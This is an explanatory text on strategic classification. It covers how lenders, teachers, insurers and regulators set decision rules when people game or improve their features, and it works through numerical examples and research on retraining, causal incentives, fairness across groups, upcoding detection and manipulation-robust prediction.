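Many lenders use a rule for a while, collect new data and retrain, without trying to predict how applicants will respond. To see where this leads, suppose there is one applicant at every whole-number score, and the lender counts each bad loan and each refused good borrower as one error.

With a cut-off of 600, the 30 applicants who start between 570 and 599 move up to 600. The lender sees 31 people with a score of exactly 600, of whom 30 default, and raises the cut-off to 601. The group then moves to 601, and the lender raises the cut-off again. Each time, one more good borrower joins the group and one bad borrower drops out. At 615, the group contains 16 good borrowers and 15 bad ones. Raising the cut-off to 616 would lose 16 good borrowers to avoid 15 bad ones, so the lender stops.

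A rule is performatively stable if retraining on the data it produces gives no reason to change it. It is performatively optimal if no other rule would do better on the data that the other rule would produce. If Risk(θ, D) is the average loss of rule θ on data D, and D(θ) is the data that θ produces, then

Stable: θ minimises Risk(θ′, D(θ)) over all θ′

Optimal: θ minimises Risk(θ′, D(θ′)) over all θ′

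The cut-off of 615 is stable but not optimal, since it leads to 15 bad loans and 630 leads to none. The lender cannot discover this from its own data, which only show what people do when the cut-off is 615. Data from a cut-off of 630 can also mislead, because nobody has a score between 600 and 629 any more, so a cut-off of 600 looks just as accurate. A lender that moved back to 600 would start the process again.

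The lender could also use a lottery. Suppose the chance of a loan rises evenly from zero at a score of 585 to one at 615. Each extra point in that range raises the chance by one thirtieth. Because the loan is worth 3 to the applicant, that increase is worth 3 ÷ 30 = 0.1, the same as the point costs. If the lender makes the rise slightly more gradual, nobody gains by paying for points.

| Rule | Bad loans | Good borrowers refused | Total that good borrowers pay for points |
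|---|---|---|---|
| Cut-off of 600 | 30 | 0 | 0 |
| Cut-off of 615, reached by retraining | 15 | 0 | 12 |
| Cut-off of 630, planned ahead | 0 | 0 | 46.5 |
| Lottery between 585 and 615 | About 3.5 | About 4 | 0 |

The most accurate rule also places the greatest burden on good borrowers. A lender that cares about both accuracy and this burden might prefer the lottery, although Podimata notes that random decisions can be legally problematic.

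#### When retraining works

Hardt and Mendler-Dünner, working with Juan Perdomo and Tijana Zrnic, proved that retraining settles on a stable rule if

ε × β ÷ γ < 1

Here ε measures how far the data move when the rule changes by one unit, β limits how abruptly the slope of the loss function changes, and γ measures how sharply the loss function curves around its lowest point. Each round of retraining multiplies the distance to the stable rule by at most εβ/γ. If this ratio is 0.5, ten rounds reduce the distance to less than a thousandth of its initial value. Under similar conditions, the stable rule is within 2Lε/γ of the optimal one, where L limits how fast the loss changes with the data.

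If people respond too strongly, retraining may never settle. In a simple example, the outcome is 1 whenever the prediction is below a half and 0 otherwise. A lender that predicts 0 sees only 1s and switches to predicting 1. It then sees only 0s and switches back.

The team also simulated retraining on credit records from 18,357 people, assuming that borrowers could change three of ten features, including their number of open credit lines. Retraining settled within a few rounds when the features were hard to change, but did not settle when they were easy to change. The records were real, but the researchers used a formula to calculate how borrowers would respond.

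The theorem does not cover the lender who stopped at 615, because a loss that counts errors jumps instead of curving smoothly. Miller, Perdomo and Zrnic (2021), in *Outside the Echo Chamber*, warn that stable rules can be far from optimal and give methods for finding the optimal rule directly. These methods work when the risk, including people's responses, has a single valley, so a search that always goes downhill reaches the lowest point. *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (2026), a survey of the field, confirms that in general neither stability nor optimality implies the other.

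An optimal rule can also be worse for the people subject to it. Suppose a borrower has a 70% chance of default, and a bank raises her interest rate if it predicts a default risk above 50%. Every percentage point above 50% in the bank's prediction adds 0.2 percentage points to her actual chance of default.

| Bank's prediction | Actual chance of default | Average squared error |
|---|---|---|
| 75% (stable) | 75% | 0.1875 |
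| 83.3% (optimal) | 76.7% | 0.1833 |

The stable prediction is exactly right, but the bank gets a lower average error by exaggerating the risk of default, because the higher interest rate makes default more likely and so easier to predict. A bank that wants to help its borrowers therefore needs an objective that includes their welfare, not just a better way to minimise error.

Unlike retraining, planning ahead requires a good model of how people respond. But with retraining, the lender makes real mistakes in each round, and the process may stop before reaching the best rule. Retraining is therefore most attractive when people respond weakly and mistakes are easy to correct.

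### Rewarding effort that the designer wants

A lender that raises its cut-off to 630 assumes that the extra points applicants gain are no evidence that they will repay. But an applicant may have gained them by paying off debts, and may now be more likely to repay. If every extra point reflects a real improvement, someone who moves from 580 to 600 is as likely to repay as someone who started at 600, and the lender should leave the cut-off where it was.

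Gaming raises the score but not the quality it is meant to measure, while improvement raises both. *How Do Classifiers Induce Agents to Invest Effort Strategically?* (Kleinberg and Raghavan, 2018) models how a designer can encourage improvement rather than gaming. In the model, a person divides limited effort among activities. The designer sees only the results, such as test scores, and chooses how much weight to give each one.

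Suppose a teacher sets a test and homework. An hour of studying adds 1 point to each, and an hour of copying answers adds 3 points to the homework only. If the test has weight w and the homework has weight 1 − w, an hour adds this much to a student's grade:

Studying: w × 1 + (1 − w) × 1 = 1

Copying: (1 − w) × 3

If the test has weight w, an hour of copying earns 3(1 − w) and an hour of studying earns 1, so studying is better when w is above 2/3. With equal weights, copying earns 1.5 an hour. With a weight of 3/4 on the test, it earns only 0.75.

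Now suppose students can also cheat on the test. An hour of cheating adds 3 points to the test, an hour of copying adds 3 to the homework, and an hour of studying adds 2 to each. With equal weights, an hour of studying adds 2 points to the overall mark, while an hour of cheating or copying adds only 1.5, even though each raises one of the two marks faster than studying does. To match an hour of studying on both marks, a student would need 40 minutes of cheating and 40 minutes of copying, or 80 minutes in total.

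If cheating and copying each added 5 points an hour, the student could get the same marks with 24 minutes of each. Then no choice of weights would make studying worthwhile. The teacher would have to make cheating harder or find something else to measure.

Kleinberg and Raghavan prove that this kind of replacement is the only obstacle. If a student cannot replace the desired effort with less effort of other kinds, some weighted sum of the marks will encourage it. More complicated formulas cannot do better, as long as higher marks never lower the grade. This helps a designer who wants a rule that people can understand, because a weighted sum is easy to publish and check. But finding the best mix of activities can be NP-hard when there are many of them.

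The method also assumes that the designer knows how each activity affects each mark and that people understand the rule. *Incentivizing Desirable Effort Profiles in Strategic Classification* (2025) relaxes the second assumption and also covers pass/fail decisions, where people stop making an effort once they expect to pass.

A rule can also discourage something useful. Kleinberg and Raghavan cite Virginia Eubanks's account of a child-welfare tool that counts a family's use of public services as a sign of risk. Families who need food stamps or public housing may avoid applying for fear of a high risk score.

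### Why the designer needs to know causes

The teacher knows that studying increases knowledge and copying does not. In other cases, it is much less clear which responses lead to real improvement. *Strategic Classification is Causal Modeling in Disguise* (Miller, Milli and Hardt, 2019) describes a software company that prefers applicants who have contributed to open-source projects, which are programs that anyone may use and help write, so applicants contribute more. If writing this code makes people better engineers, the company's rule improves them. But if good engineers just tend to write such code in their spare time, the extra contributions will not make anyone more skilled. Records of past applicants can look the same in both cases.

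Miller and colleagues define the improvement that a rule brings about as

Improvement = average quality after people respond − average quality before

"Strategic Classification Is Causal Modeling in Disguise" proves that any method that could always find a decision rule that leads people to improve could also discover which features cause which. For each pair of linked features, the method could be used to check whether any rule that made people change the first would raise the second. Researchers generally cannot learn the direction of cause and effect from observational data alone, so a designer also needs experiments or prior knowledge of causes to find such rules reliably.

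The designer needs to know how hard it is for people to change each feature, as well as whether the feature affects quality, so removing every feature that has no effect on quality is not enough. A test score does not cause knowledge, but a test still encourages learning if studying is the easiest way to pass it. A feature that does affect quality may be too hard for anyone to change.

One objection is that the same feature can change for different reasons. *Learning under Imitative Strategic Behavior with Unforeseeable Outcomes* (2024) argues that people often alter features indirectly, through things the decision-maker cannot see, so labeling a feature as causal or not may be meaningless. For example, a higher test score may come from studying or from cheating. In such cases, the designer should ask what people are likely to do to raise the score, as Kleinberg and Raghavan do.

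Miller and colleagues add that calling behaviour "gaming" is often a moral judgement made from the operator's point of view. People may have good reasons to want some control over a rule that affects them.

#### Learning causes from people's responses

When a decision-maker changes its rule, people's responses can reveal which features affect the outcome. Suppose past borrowers with more savings also had more credit cards and repaid more often. A lender wants to know whether either feature makes people repay. It gives one randomly chosen group of applicants extra points for having more cards. They open two more cards each but repay no more often than before. It gives another randomly chosen group extra points for savings. They save more, and their repayment rate rises from 80% to 86%. Saving more, unlike opening more cards, therefore seems to make people more likely to repay.

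Podimata describes two methods that use this idea. Yonadav Shavit and colleagues assume that outcomes are a weighted sum of features and that the decision-maker can test different rules. They give separate methods for improving people's outcomes, predicting outcomes after people respond, and estimating the true effect of each feature. These aims can require different rules. For example, a feature that has no effect on repayment may still help predict who will repay, but rewarding it wastes people's effort.

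Yahav Bechavod and colleagues (2021) show that a decision-maker can learn each feature's true effect by retraining after each batch of people. When a rule rewards a feature, people change it, which separates its effect from those of features that used to rise and fall with it. As the estimates approach the true values, the rule increasingly rewards changes that improve outcomes. Gaming helps the decision-maker learn here, whereas in the lender's earlier retraining it only obscured who would repay.

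Both methods have drawbacks. A lender may have to wait years to see who repays, and some applicants will meanwhile spend money on changes that do them no good. *Causal Strategic Classification* (2023) focuses on accuracy instead, and presents a learning method that accounts for changes in both people's features and their true outcomes.

### When people do not respond as expected

The 630 cut-off works only if the lender is right about how applicants behave. The next table shows the lender's errors if only some applicants respond, assuming that those who respond are spread evenly over the scores.

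| Share who respond | Errors with a cut-off of 600 | With 615 | With 630 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone | 30 | 15 | 0 |
| Half | 15 | 15 | 15 |
| Nobody | 0 | 15 | 30 |

If fewer than half respond, the lender would do better to ignore gaming than to plan for it. A low cut-off lets in bad borrowers, while a high one shuts out good borrowers who do not know the rule or cannot raise their scores enough to meet it. A cut-off of 615 is a compromise that never does very well or very badly.

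According to Podimata, *Alternative Microfoundations for Strategic Classification* (2021), by Meena Jagadeesan and colleagues, shows that the standard methods are brittle when people do not respond exactly as the model predicts. Jagadeesan and colleagues propose assuming that each person responds to a slightly inaccurate version of the rule. Some applicants would then stop short of the cut-off and others would go past it, so a small change in the rule would no longer make many of them change their behavior at once. Raman Ebrahimi and colleagues (2024) consider people who overestimate the importance of some features and underestimate that of others, which can also make them overshoot or undershoot the cut-off.

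Misjudging the cost of a point causes similar problems. Suppose a point costs 0.075 instead of 0.1. Applicants will then pay for up to 40 points, and a lender using the 630 cut-off will accept ten people who will not repay. If a point costs 0.15, applicants will pay for only 20, and the lender will refuse ten people who would repay. Podimata reports a proof by Elan Rosenfeld and Nir Rosenfeld (2024) that training on a single assumed cost gives no useful guarantee unless that cost is exactly right.

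They recommend choosing the rule whose worst-case loss is smallest across a range of plausible costs. If the lender thinks a point costs between 0.075 and 0.15, the best cut-off by this standard is 630, which makes at most ten errors. A cut-off of 620 would be perfect if points cost 0.15, but would let in 20 bad borrowers if they cost 0.075.

The better remedy is to measure how people respond, as a field experiment in Kenya did. Such evidence is still rare. In 2025 Podimata wrote that the field had yet to find a concrete area in which to use its methods and compare them with others, and suggested recommendation systems and health insurance.

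### Measuring gaming in real data

American health insurance is a good place to look for gaming because the payment rule is public and the sums are large. In Medicare Advantage, the government pays private insurers to cover people who would otherwise have government insurance, and it pays more for sicker patients. Recording false diagnoses to earn the higher payments is illegal and is called upcoding. *Who's Gaming the System?* (Chang, Warrenburg et al., 2024) cites an estimate that upcoding costs taxpayers over $12 billion a year. The government spent only about $100 million on audits in 2023, so it needs to know which insurers to examine first.

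Chang and colleagues assume that each insurer chooses how many diagnoses to report by maximising

Payment − λ × cost of the false diagnoses

where a lower λ means that the insurer is more willing to cheat. The government cannot calculate λ from the number of diagnoses, because it does not know how sick the patients really are. In one example, the first insurer has λ = 10 and the second has λ = 30:

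| | Patients who have the disease | Patients reported as having it | Falsely reported |
|---|---|---|---|
| First insurer | 5% | 10% | 5% |
| Second insurer | 12% | About 13.7% | About 1.7% |

The second insurer reports more diagnoses, but the first cheats three times as much. An auditor who looked only at the reported rates would pick the wrong insurer.

Chang and colleagues prove that the government can still rank the insurers by how many diagnoses each would report for the same patients. Nobody can observe this directly, so the researchers estimate it by comparing patients with similar recorded characteristics at different insurers. In simulated data, their method found the worst offenders with fewer audits than methods that looked for unusual records, because it ranked those offenders higher. In real Medicare claims, the rankings were correlated with the prevalence of for-profit healthcare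 providers, which other researchers suspect of encouraging upcoding.

This correlation is encouraging, but it does not prove that the insurers at the top of the list were cheating. The method treats every unexplained difference in diagnoses as gaming. An insurer would look guilty if its patients were sicker in ways the records do not show, or if its doctors were better at finding real illnesses. The ranking is therefore suitable for choosing which insurers to audit but not for deciding which ones to punish.

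Zapzalka, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *Estimating Misreporting in the Presence of Genuine Modification*, try to separate false reports from real changes in patients' health. Their method relies on the fact that a real illness has consequences and a false diagnosis does not. They first measure those consequences where nobody has a reason to lie, such as among patients whom the government insures directly. In simplified form,

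Share of false diagnoses = (true effect − apparent effect) ÷ true effect

Suppose diabetes adds $5,000 a year to the medical costs of patients with government insurance, but at a private insurer, patients with a diabetes diagnosis cost only $4,000 a year more than similar patients without one. The estimated share of false diagnoses at the private insurer is then (5,000 − 4,000) ÷ 5,000 = 20%. Patients without diabetes add no extra cost, so if a fifth of the diagnoses are false, the average extra cost falls by a fifth.

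Zapzalka and colleagues found that their method estimated false reporting better than the alternatives they tried, on partly simulated data and on Medicare records. It gives a rate for each insurer rather than a ranking, but it relies on the strong assumption that the illness has the same effect on similar patients whoever insures them. If all the private insurer's diagnoses were true but it treated diabetes for $4,000 instead of $5,000, the formula would still give a false diagnosis rate of 20%. An auditor can reduce this risk by choosing a consequence of the illness that the insurer has little influence over, such as a laboratory result instead of a bill.

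## Checking which groups bear the cost

A lender that raises its credit-score cut-off from 600 to 630 to offset gaming assumes that every applicant can gain 30 points. This is harder for some groups because raising a score takes money, time and knowledge. A borrower with savings can pay off a card balance in a day, while someone who lives from one payday to the next may need a year.

### Two groups and one cut-off

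Suppose the lender has two groups of applicants, with one person in each group at every whole-number score. As before, a loan is worth 3 to an applicant, and people repay if their original score is at least 600. Each added point costs members of the low-cost group 0.1, so they will raise their scores by up to 30 points to get a loan. Each point costs members of the high-cost group 0.2, so they will add only up to 15.

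With a cut-off of 630, the lender makes no mistakes about the low-cost group, but it refuses the 15 members of the high-cost group who start between 600 and 614, all of whom would repay. With a cut-off of 615, it makes no mistakes about the high-cost group, but it lends to 15 members of the low-cost group who start between 585 and 599 and will not repay. A cut-off of 620 produces ten bad loans and five wrongful refusals. The lender could avoid both kinds of error by using 630 for the low-cost group and 615 for the high-cost group, but this is seldom lawful when the groups differ by race or sex.

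In *The Disparate Effects of Strategic Manipulation*, Hu, Immorlica and Vaughan (2018) prove that this pattern of errors always occurs in their model, where everyone faces the same published rule. A lender that minimises its errors chooses a cut-off between the ideal ones for the two groups, here 615 and 630. Any cut-off in that range mistakenly accepts only members of the low-cost group and mistakenly refuses only members of the high-cost group. The same is true of rules with many features if changing each feature has a fixed cost per unit.

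In the loan example, the lender makes 15 errors at any cut-off in the range, so it has no reason to prefer one end. If each extra point cost more than the last, and one group's costs were still a fixed multiple of the other's, the lender would choose the highest cut-off in the range. The high-cost group would then suffer all the errors.

### Social burden

Counting errors leaves out what people must pay to be accepted. Milli, Miller and colleagues (2018), in *The Social Cost of Strategic Classification*, measure this with two quantities:

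Social burden = average, over qualified people, of the lowest cost at which each could be accepted

Burden gap = social burden of the high-cost group − social burden of the low-cost group

A qualified person who is already above the cut-off counts as zero. If each group has 100 qualified applicants, with scores from 600 to 699, the results are:

| Cut-off | Bad loans (all low-cost group) | Good borrowers refused (all high-cost group) | Burden, low-cost group | Burden, high-cost group | Burden gap |
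|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 615 | 15 | 0 | 0.120 | 0.240 | 0.120 |
| 622 | 8 | 7 | 0.253 | 0.506 | 0.253 |
| 630 | 0 | 15 | 0.465 | 0.930 | 0.465 |

Social burden includes what refused applicants would have had to spend to be accepted, even though they spent nothing. With a cut-off of 630, qualified members of the low-cost group spend 46.5 in total, while those of the high-cost group spend only 24, because 15 of them give up. An auditor who added up only actual spending would wrongly conclude that the low-cost group had the harder time.

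Milli and colleagues assume that looking more likely to repay costs applicants more but does not make them better borrowers. They prove that any rule that is more accurate than the ordinary cut-off once people respond to it also has a higher social burden. Such a rule also widens the burden gap between groups if changes cost one group a fixed multiple of what they cost the other. Under fairly general conditions, it does the same if the costs are equal but qualified members of one group tend to start with lower scores. For example, if an employer treats grammatical errors as a sign of carelessness, careful non-native speakers will start with lower scores than careful native speakers because they make more errors.

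Milli and colleagues used 301,536 American credit scores, rescaled to run from 0 to 100. Among borrowers who had repaid their debts, Black borrowers tended to have lower scores than white borrowers. As the researchers raised the cut-off, the gap between the two groups in the burden of reaching it grew, and it grew faster when they assumed that scores were harder to raise. The difference in scores comes from real data, but the researchers simulated the burden because nobody observed what it took for borrowers to raise their scores.

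Milli and colleagues also cite evidence from universities that even a policy meant to help can burden groups unequally. Many universities let new parents of either sex stop the "tenure clock" for a year, giving them longer to produce the research they need for a permanent post. The policy widened the gap between the shares of men and women who got tenure. The suggested explanation is that women did more of the childcare, so men got more research done in the extra year.

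### How a subsidy can leave everyone worse off

One remedy is to pay part of the high-cost group's expenses. If a lender with a cut-off of 615 offers to pay half, both groups pay 0.1 per point, so the lender can raise the cut-off to 630 and make no errors.

No applicant gains from the subsidy. A member of the high-cost group who starts at 610 used to pay 1 for the five points she needed, and now pays 2, half the price of the 20 points she needs. Good borrowers in the low-cost group also have to buy more points, and 15 other members of that group lose their loans. The lender gains if avoiding those 15 bad loans is worth more to it than the subsidy costs.

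Hu and colleagues prove that a subsidy can leave the group receiving it worse off, even when the lender accounts for the subsidy's cost and chooses the best combination of subsidy and cut-off. In one of their examples, the lender pays about 44% of the high-cost group's expenses and raises the cut-off from 0.40 to 0.55, on a scale from 0 to 1. Some qualified members of that group are then no longer accepted, and those who still pay to be accepted pay more than before, despite the subsidy.

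The theorem proves only that a subsidy can hurt the people it is meant to help. If the lender's original cut-off had been 630, the same subsidy would have brought in the 15 good borrowers it had refused and halved what the others paid. Hu and colleagues therefore advise anyone who offers a subsidy to keep classifying people as before. But with the cut-off held at 615, the cheaper points would also let in 15 members of the high-cost group who will not repay.

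### When training for parity backfires

The lender might instead train its rule with a parity constraint. *Unfairness Despite Awareness* (Estornell, Das and colleagues, 2021) shows that this can lead to a fairness reversal, even if changes cost everyone the same. Once people respond, the classifier trained for parity is less fair than one trained without the constraint, by the same measure of fairness used in its training.

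Suppose an advantaged and a disadvantaged group each have 100 applicants, with these original scores:

| Original score | Advantaged group | Disadvantaged group | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 560 or more | 75 | 65 | 10 |
| 580 or more | 70 | 50 | 20 |
| 600 or more | 60 | 30 | 30 |
| 620 or more | 35 | 20 | 15 |

An ordinary classifier with a cut-off of 600 accepts 60 people from one group and 30 from the other. A developer who wants more equal acceptance rates raises the cut-off to 620, which narrows the gap from 30 people to 15.

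Now suppose everyone can gain 20 points. The ordinary cut-off of 600 then lets in everyone who started at 580 or above, so its gap falls to 20. The stricter cut-off of 620 lets in everyone who started at 600 or above, so its gap rises to 30. Before the gains, the stricter cut-off had reduced the gap by refusing people who scored between 600 and 620, most of whom belonged to the advantaged group. With 20 more points, they can all pass.

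The developer could instead have lowered the cut-off to 580. The gap would then be 20 if nobody responded and 10 if everyone did, because people's responses would widen access further.

Estornell and colleagues prove that, for rules based on a single score, a reversal occurs for some range of how far people can move exactly when the parity-trained rule has the higher cut-off. They assume that each group's share of applicants changes fairly regularly with the score. The later version, *Group-Fair Classification with Strategic Agents* (2023), confirms that reversal does not occur when the classifier achieves parity by becoming more inclusive, though this usually means accepting more unqualified people.

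With many features, the theory proves only that some data and some pattern of costs will produce a reversal. Estornell and colleagues therefore ran simulations using data on law students, local crime rates and criminal defendants. They trained several kinds of classifier with and without parity constraints, then calculated how people would respond. Reversals were common in the law-school and crime data but infrequent in the defendant data. A developer can't tell whether to expect reversals without running the comparison.

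Lv, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Partial Fairness Awareness*, prove that in their model a developer who keeps the parity constraint secret to avoid the problem accepts fewer qualified people and makes both groups spend more on changing their features. They suggest publishing a list of possible constraints without revealing which one is in force, and letting people work it out over repeated attempts. In their experiments, this did better than full disclosure or full secrecy. It is less suitable for loans, since someone who applies once has no chance to learn. Once people have worked out the constraint, they know as much as they would under full disclosure.

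### Unequal knowledge of the rule

Groups can also differ in what they know. When a lender keeps its rule secret, people learn about it from friends and relatives who have applied. In *Information Discrepancy in Strategic Learning* (Bechavod, Podimata and colleagues, 2021), each group can learn only about features that vary among its own members. If everyone in a group rents, for example, they can't learn from one another how the lender treats mortgages.

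Suppose that improving a mortgage record or a rent record does twice as much for repayment as saving more. Homeowners know only that mortgages and savings count, and renters know only that rent and savings count. A lender that wants to make borrowers as reliable as possible should give all three features equal weight because, although savings do the least good, both groups will respond to a reward for them. With the total size of the weights fixed, equal weights produce a combined improvement of 1.15, compared with 1.11 for weights that match each feature's true effect.

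Bechavod and colleagues prove that even a lender with this generous aim can cause one group's true quality to fall. This can happen only if the groups differ both in what they know and in their pattern of costs, such as when changing one feature makes another harder to change for only one group. If one group's costs are a fixed multiple of the other's, as in the loan example, neither group gets worse, though one may improve much more.

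They also ran simulations on Taiwanese credit records and American census data. Every group improved when they assumed equal costs, though the gains sometimes differed a lot, as between younger and older borrowers in Taiwan. Some groups got worse when they assumed unequal costs. The researchers had to guess who learns from whom, so they divided people by age, education, marital status or country.

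In *The Disparate Effects of Partial Information in Bayesian Strategic Learning*, Avasarala, Wang and Ziani (2025) study what happens when everyone gets the same vague information. People who take it at face value put too much effort into changes that hardly matter. This can hurt the group that finds it easier to change more than the other group, because its members make larger changes.

In a simple version of the model, one feature has a true weight of 1, and changing it costs one group twice as much as the other. This is the average net gain when people see the weight with a random error:

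| Typical size of the error | Low-cost group | High-cost group |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.25 |
| 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 1.5 | −0.63 | −0.31 |

The gap disappears when the error is 1, but only because neither group gains anything. A lender that looked only at the gap might think it was fair to confuse everyone.

Avasarala and colleagues also consider more careful people, who combine the information with what they already believed. Then the gap stays within limits, and it is often smallest when the lender reveals part of the rule. This theorem covers only one way of forming beliefs, and Podimata notes that researchers have not settled on a standard model of partial knowledge.

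### What to measure

Most of the simulations above use assumed costs, so a lender that wants to check its own rule has to estimate the actual costs. It should start with the groups the law protects, then add others whose costs or knowledge are likely to differ, such as people on low incomes or those whose relatives have never had a bank loan.

For each group and each feature that applicants can change, the lender needs to know:

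- how much money and time a typical change takes
- how many people know that the feature counts
- how many people make the change when they have a reason to.

A survey can give rough answers to the first two questions. For the third, the lender could offer a randomly chosen part of each group a reward for changing one feature and count how many people change it. Hu and colleagues treat a fee as a higher cost for poor people, because the same sum matters more to them. A designer who measures costs this way should not count poverty again through the welfare weights.

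Before deployment, the lender can use these estimates to calculate the wrongful refusals, wrongful acceptances and social burden in each group. It should do this for several cut-offs, and for an ordinary rule as well as any rule trained for parity. It should also repeat the calculation assuming that nobody responds, that everyone responds, and that only the group that can respond more easily does so.

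After deployment, the lender can look at people who score exactly at the cut-off. With a cut-off of 620, ten of the 31 people with that score in the low-cost group default, while all 16 in the high-cost group repay. This difference shows that the cut-off is easier for the low-cost group to reach.

With a cut-off of 630, nobody defaults in either group, so repayment records look perfect even though the lender is refusing 15 good borrowers. The lender would discover this only by making trial loans to a few randomly chosen applicants below the cut-off. Those who score between 600 and 614 would all repay. Trial loans miss people who never apply because they expect the cost to be too high, so the lender should also compare each group's share of applicants with its share of the local population.

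### Choosing a remedy

If a feature is expensive for applicants to change and adds little accuracy, the simplest remedy is to stop using it. Milli and colleagues give the example of a university that no longer requires a standardised test, which can cost applicants hundreds of dollars. Dropping the test can fail to help poor applicants if the university then relies more on something even harder for them to obtain, such as unpaid work experience. If the feature is too useful to drop, lowering the cut-off reduces both the burden and the gap between groups, but a lender that does this must accept more bad loans.

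Another option is to change the training objective. *Addressing Strategic Manipulation Disparities in Fair Classification* (2022) starts from the finding that people from minority groups often face higher costs to change their features, and proposes a method that reduces those costs directly. In *Minimax Group Fairness in Strategic Classification*, Diana, Sharifi-Malvajerdi and Vakilian (2024) minimise the highest error rate of any group. They prove that an efficient algorithm can come close to the best such rule when costs are separable and there are few groups.

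In the loan example, this method would choose a cut-off of about 622, which results in eight mistaken loans in the low-cost group and seven mistaken refusals in the high-cost group. A lender that uses this method should report the two kinds of error separately, because the error totals alone make the groups look evenly treated.

#### Random cut-offs

Any fixed cut-off also treats some very similar people differently. With a cut-off of 630, a member of the low-cost group who starts at 600 bears a cost of 3 and gets a loan, while one who starts at 599 bears no cost and gets no loan. *Individual Fairness In Strategic Classification* (Zuo and Khalili, 2026) proves that fixed cut-offs generally violate individual fairness in both the decision and the cost.

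Zuo and Khalili's remedy is to draw the cut-off at random before people respond. Suppose every cut-off between 615 and 645 is equally likely. The person at 600 then has a 50% chance of getting a loan, since they get one if the cut-off is 630 or less. The person at 599 has a chance of about 47%. Zuo and Khalili prove that individual fairness holds if no narrow range of cut-offs is too likely, and they give a fast way to find the most accurate lottery that meets this condition.

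The lottery makes an average of 7.5 errors in the low-cost group, where a fixed cut-off of 630 makes none. Two identical applicants can get different results if they face different draws. The lottery does not help the high-cost group either, because the average cut-off is still 630. Zuo and Khalili extend their method to equalise acceptance rates between groups, but this requires a separate lottery for each group, which may be as unlawful as separate cut-offs.

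#### Limits on unequal effort

When a change makes people better borrowers, the lender may want to encourage it equally in every group. But equalising acceptance rates can make incentives less equal, according to research by Alhanouti and Naghizadeh cited in *Desirable Effort Fairness and Optimality Trade-offs in Strategic Learning* (Efthymiou, Fedorova and Podimata, 2025). Efthymiou, Fedorova and Podimata propose limiting the difference in effort between groups directly. An outside body, such as a regulator, decides which changes are desirable and how to measure the difference. The lender then decides how large a difference to allow and looks for the best rule within that limit.

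Suppose each group's extra saving equals the weight on savings divided by the group's cost. With a weight of 1 and costs of 1 and 2, the groups save 1 and 0.5. If the lender allows a difference of at most 0.25 and can change only the weight, it must halve the weight. The groups then save 0.5 and 0.25, so the limit reduces saving in both. A lender with more features to choose from may be able to avoid this by rewarding one that both groups can change.

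Efthymiou and colleagues prove limits on how much accuracy a lender can lose in this way. In their experiments on census data, with assumed costs, the loss was greatest when the groups differed most in the features that the outside body wanted to encourage. A regulator could instead require only that the disadvantaged group's incentive be at least as strong as the other group's. This one-sided rule would not penalise the lender for giving the disadvantaged group extra encouragement, but finding the best policy under it is computationally intractable, so Efthymiou and colleagues offer an approximation.

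## Publishing the rule without losing accuracy

A lender that has chosen its rule must also decide whether to publish it. Many organisations keep their scoring rules secret because they expect people who know a rule to game it. If they are right, a published rule cannot stay accurate.

Some evidence supports them. Björkegren, Blumenstock and Knight (2020), in *Manipulation-Proof Machine Learning*, cite research from Colombia, where local officials learned the formula that decided who qualified for a public programme. The manipulation that followed amounted to 7% of the national health and social security budget. In Indonesia, after a census asked people whether they owned a flat-screen television, they under-reported ownership by 16% in a later survey to look poorer.

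But people can still discover a secret rule. In 2015 Bloomberg reported that a fraudster had used 30 SIM cards to study a phone-based lender's decisions for several months, then taken $30,000 in a day and vanished. Organisations that rely on secrecy usually retrain their rules as well, but a social media platform, for example, may take years to notice that someone has gamed its ranking. An organisation also cannot keep its rule secret where the law requires disclosure.

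### Fitting the rule to the gamed data

Björkegren, Blumenstock and Knight propose an alternative in *Manipulation-Robust Prediction* (2025), a later version of their paper. Assuming that people will know the rule, they predict how each person will respond, then choose the rule that works best on the data people will produce. They call such a rule strategy-robust.

Take a rule with one feature, such as the number of calls a person makes in a week:

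Decision = α + β × feature

The decision might be the size of a loan or grant, and everyone wants it to be larger. Each person has a natural level of the feature, x, and pays a cost to move away from it. If the cost rises with the square of the change, the person maximises

α + β × (x + change) − (c ÷ 2) × change²

When a person changes a behavior by one more unit, this adds β to the decision and about c times the change so far to the person's cost. The person stops when these are equal, so the total change is β ÷ c. If the rule pays 0.6 cents per call and c is 0.48, the person makes 1.25 extra calls. If it pays the same per text and c is 0.035, the person sends about 17 extra texts.

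With several features, β becomes a list of weights and C a matrix of costs, which can also record whether changing one feature makes another easier to change. Behaviour then shifts from x to

x + C⁻¹β

where multiplying by C⁻¹ does the work of dividing by c. If y is the decision that the designer would make with full information, the two ways of fitting a rule are:

Standard: minimise the average of (y − α − β′x)²

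Strategy-robust: minimise the average of (y − α − β′(x + C⁻¹β))²

Here β′x is the sum of each feature multiplied by its weight. In the second formula, β appears twice because a larger weight makes the rule rely more on a feature and also makes people change that feature more.

Björkegren and colleagues simulated a case with three features, in which the most informative feature was the easiest to change and half the people could game the rule ten times as easily as the rest. The standard rule had an average squared error of 0.25 on the original data and about 4,200 once people responded. When retrained, it alternated between two bad rules. The strategy-robust rule had an error of about 7. They chose these numbers to show how much damage gaming can do, so we can't infer much about ordinary cases from the size of the difference.

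### Why uneven gaming does the damage

Gaming does not always make a rule less accurate. If c is the same for everyone and the rule uses one feature, everyone shifts that feature by β ÷ c, which shifts their decisions by β² ÷ c. The designer can subtract β² ÷ c from α and get exactly the decisions it would have made without gaming. The lender that raised its cut-off from 600 to 630 made the same kind of correction.

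The difficulty arises when some people can game more easily than others. Write g for a person's ease of gaming, which is 1 ÷ c, so that the person's feature shifts by gβ. Suppose that the right decision is simply y = x, that x and g each have a variance of 1, and that they are unrelated. The error for each person is

x − α − β(x + gβ) = (1 − β)x − β²g − α

The intercept α removes the average error. What remains is

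Average squared error = (1 − β)² + β⁴

The first term is the loss from giving too little weight to an informative feature. The second is the noise from uneven gaming.

| Weight, β | Loss from too little weight | Loss from uneven gaming | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.68 | 0.10 | 0.22 | 0.32 |
| 0.59 | 0.17 | 0.12 | 0.29 |
| 0.4 | 0.36 | 0.03 | 0.39 |
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |

A weight of 1 would be perfect if nobody responded to the rule, but once people respond, it is no better than ignoring the feature. The best weight is then about 0.59, which reduces the error to 0.29. If nobody responds, however, this lower weight produces an error of 0.17 that a weight of 1 would avoid.

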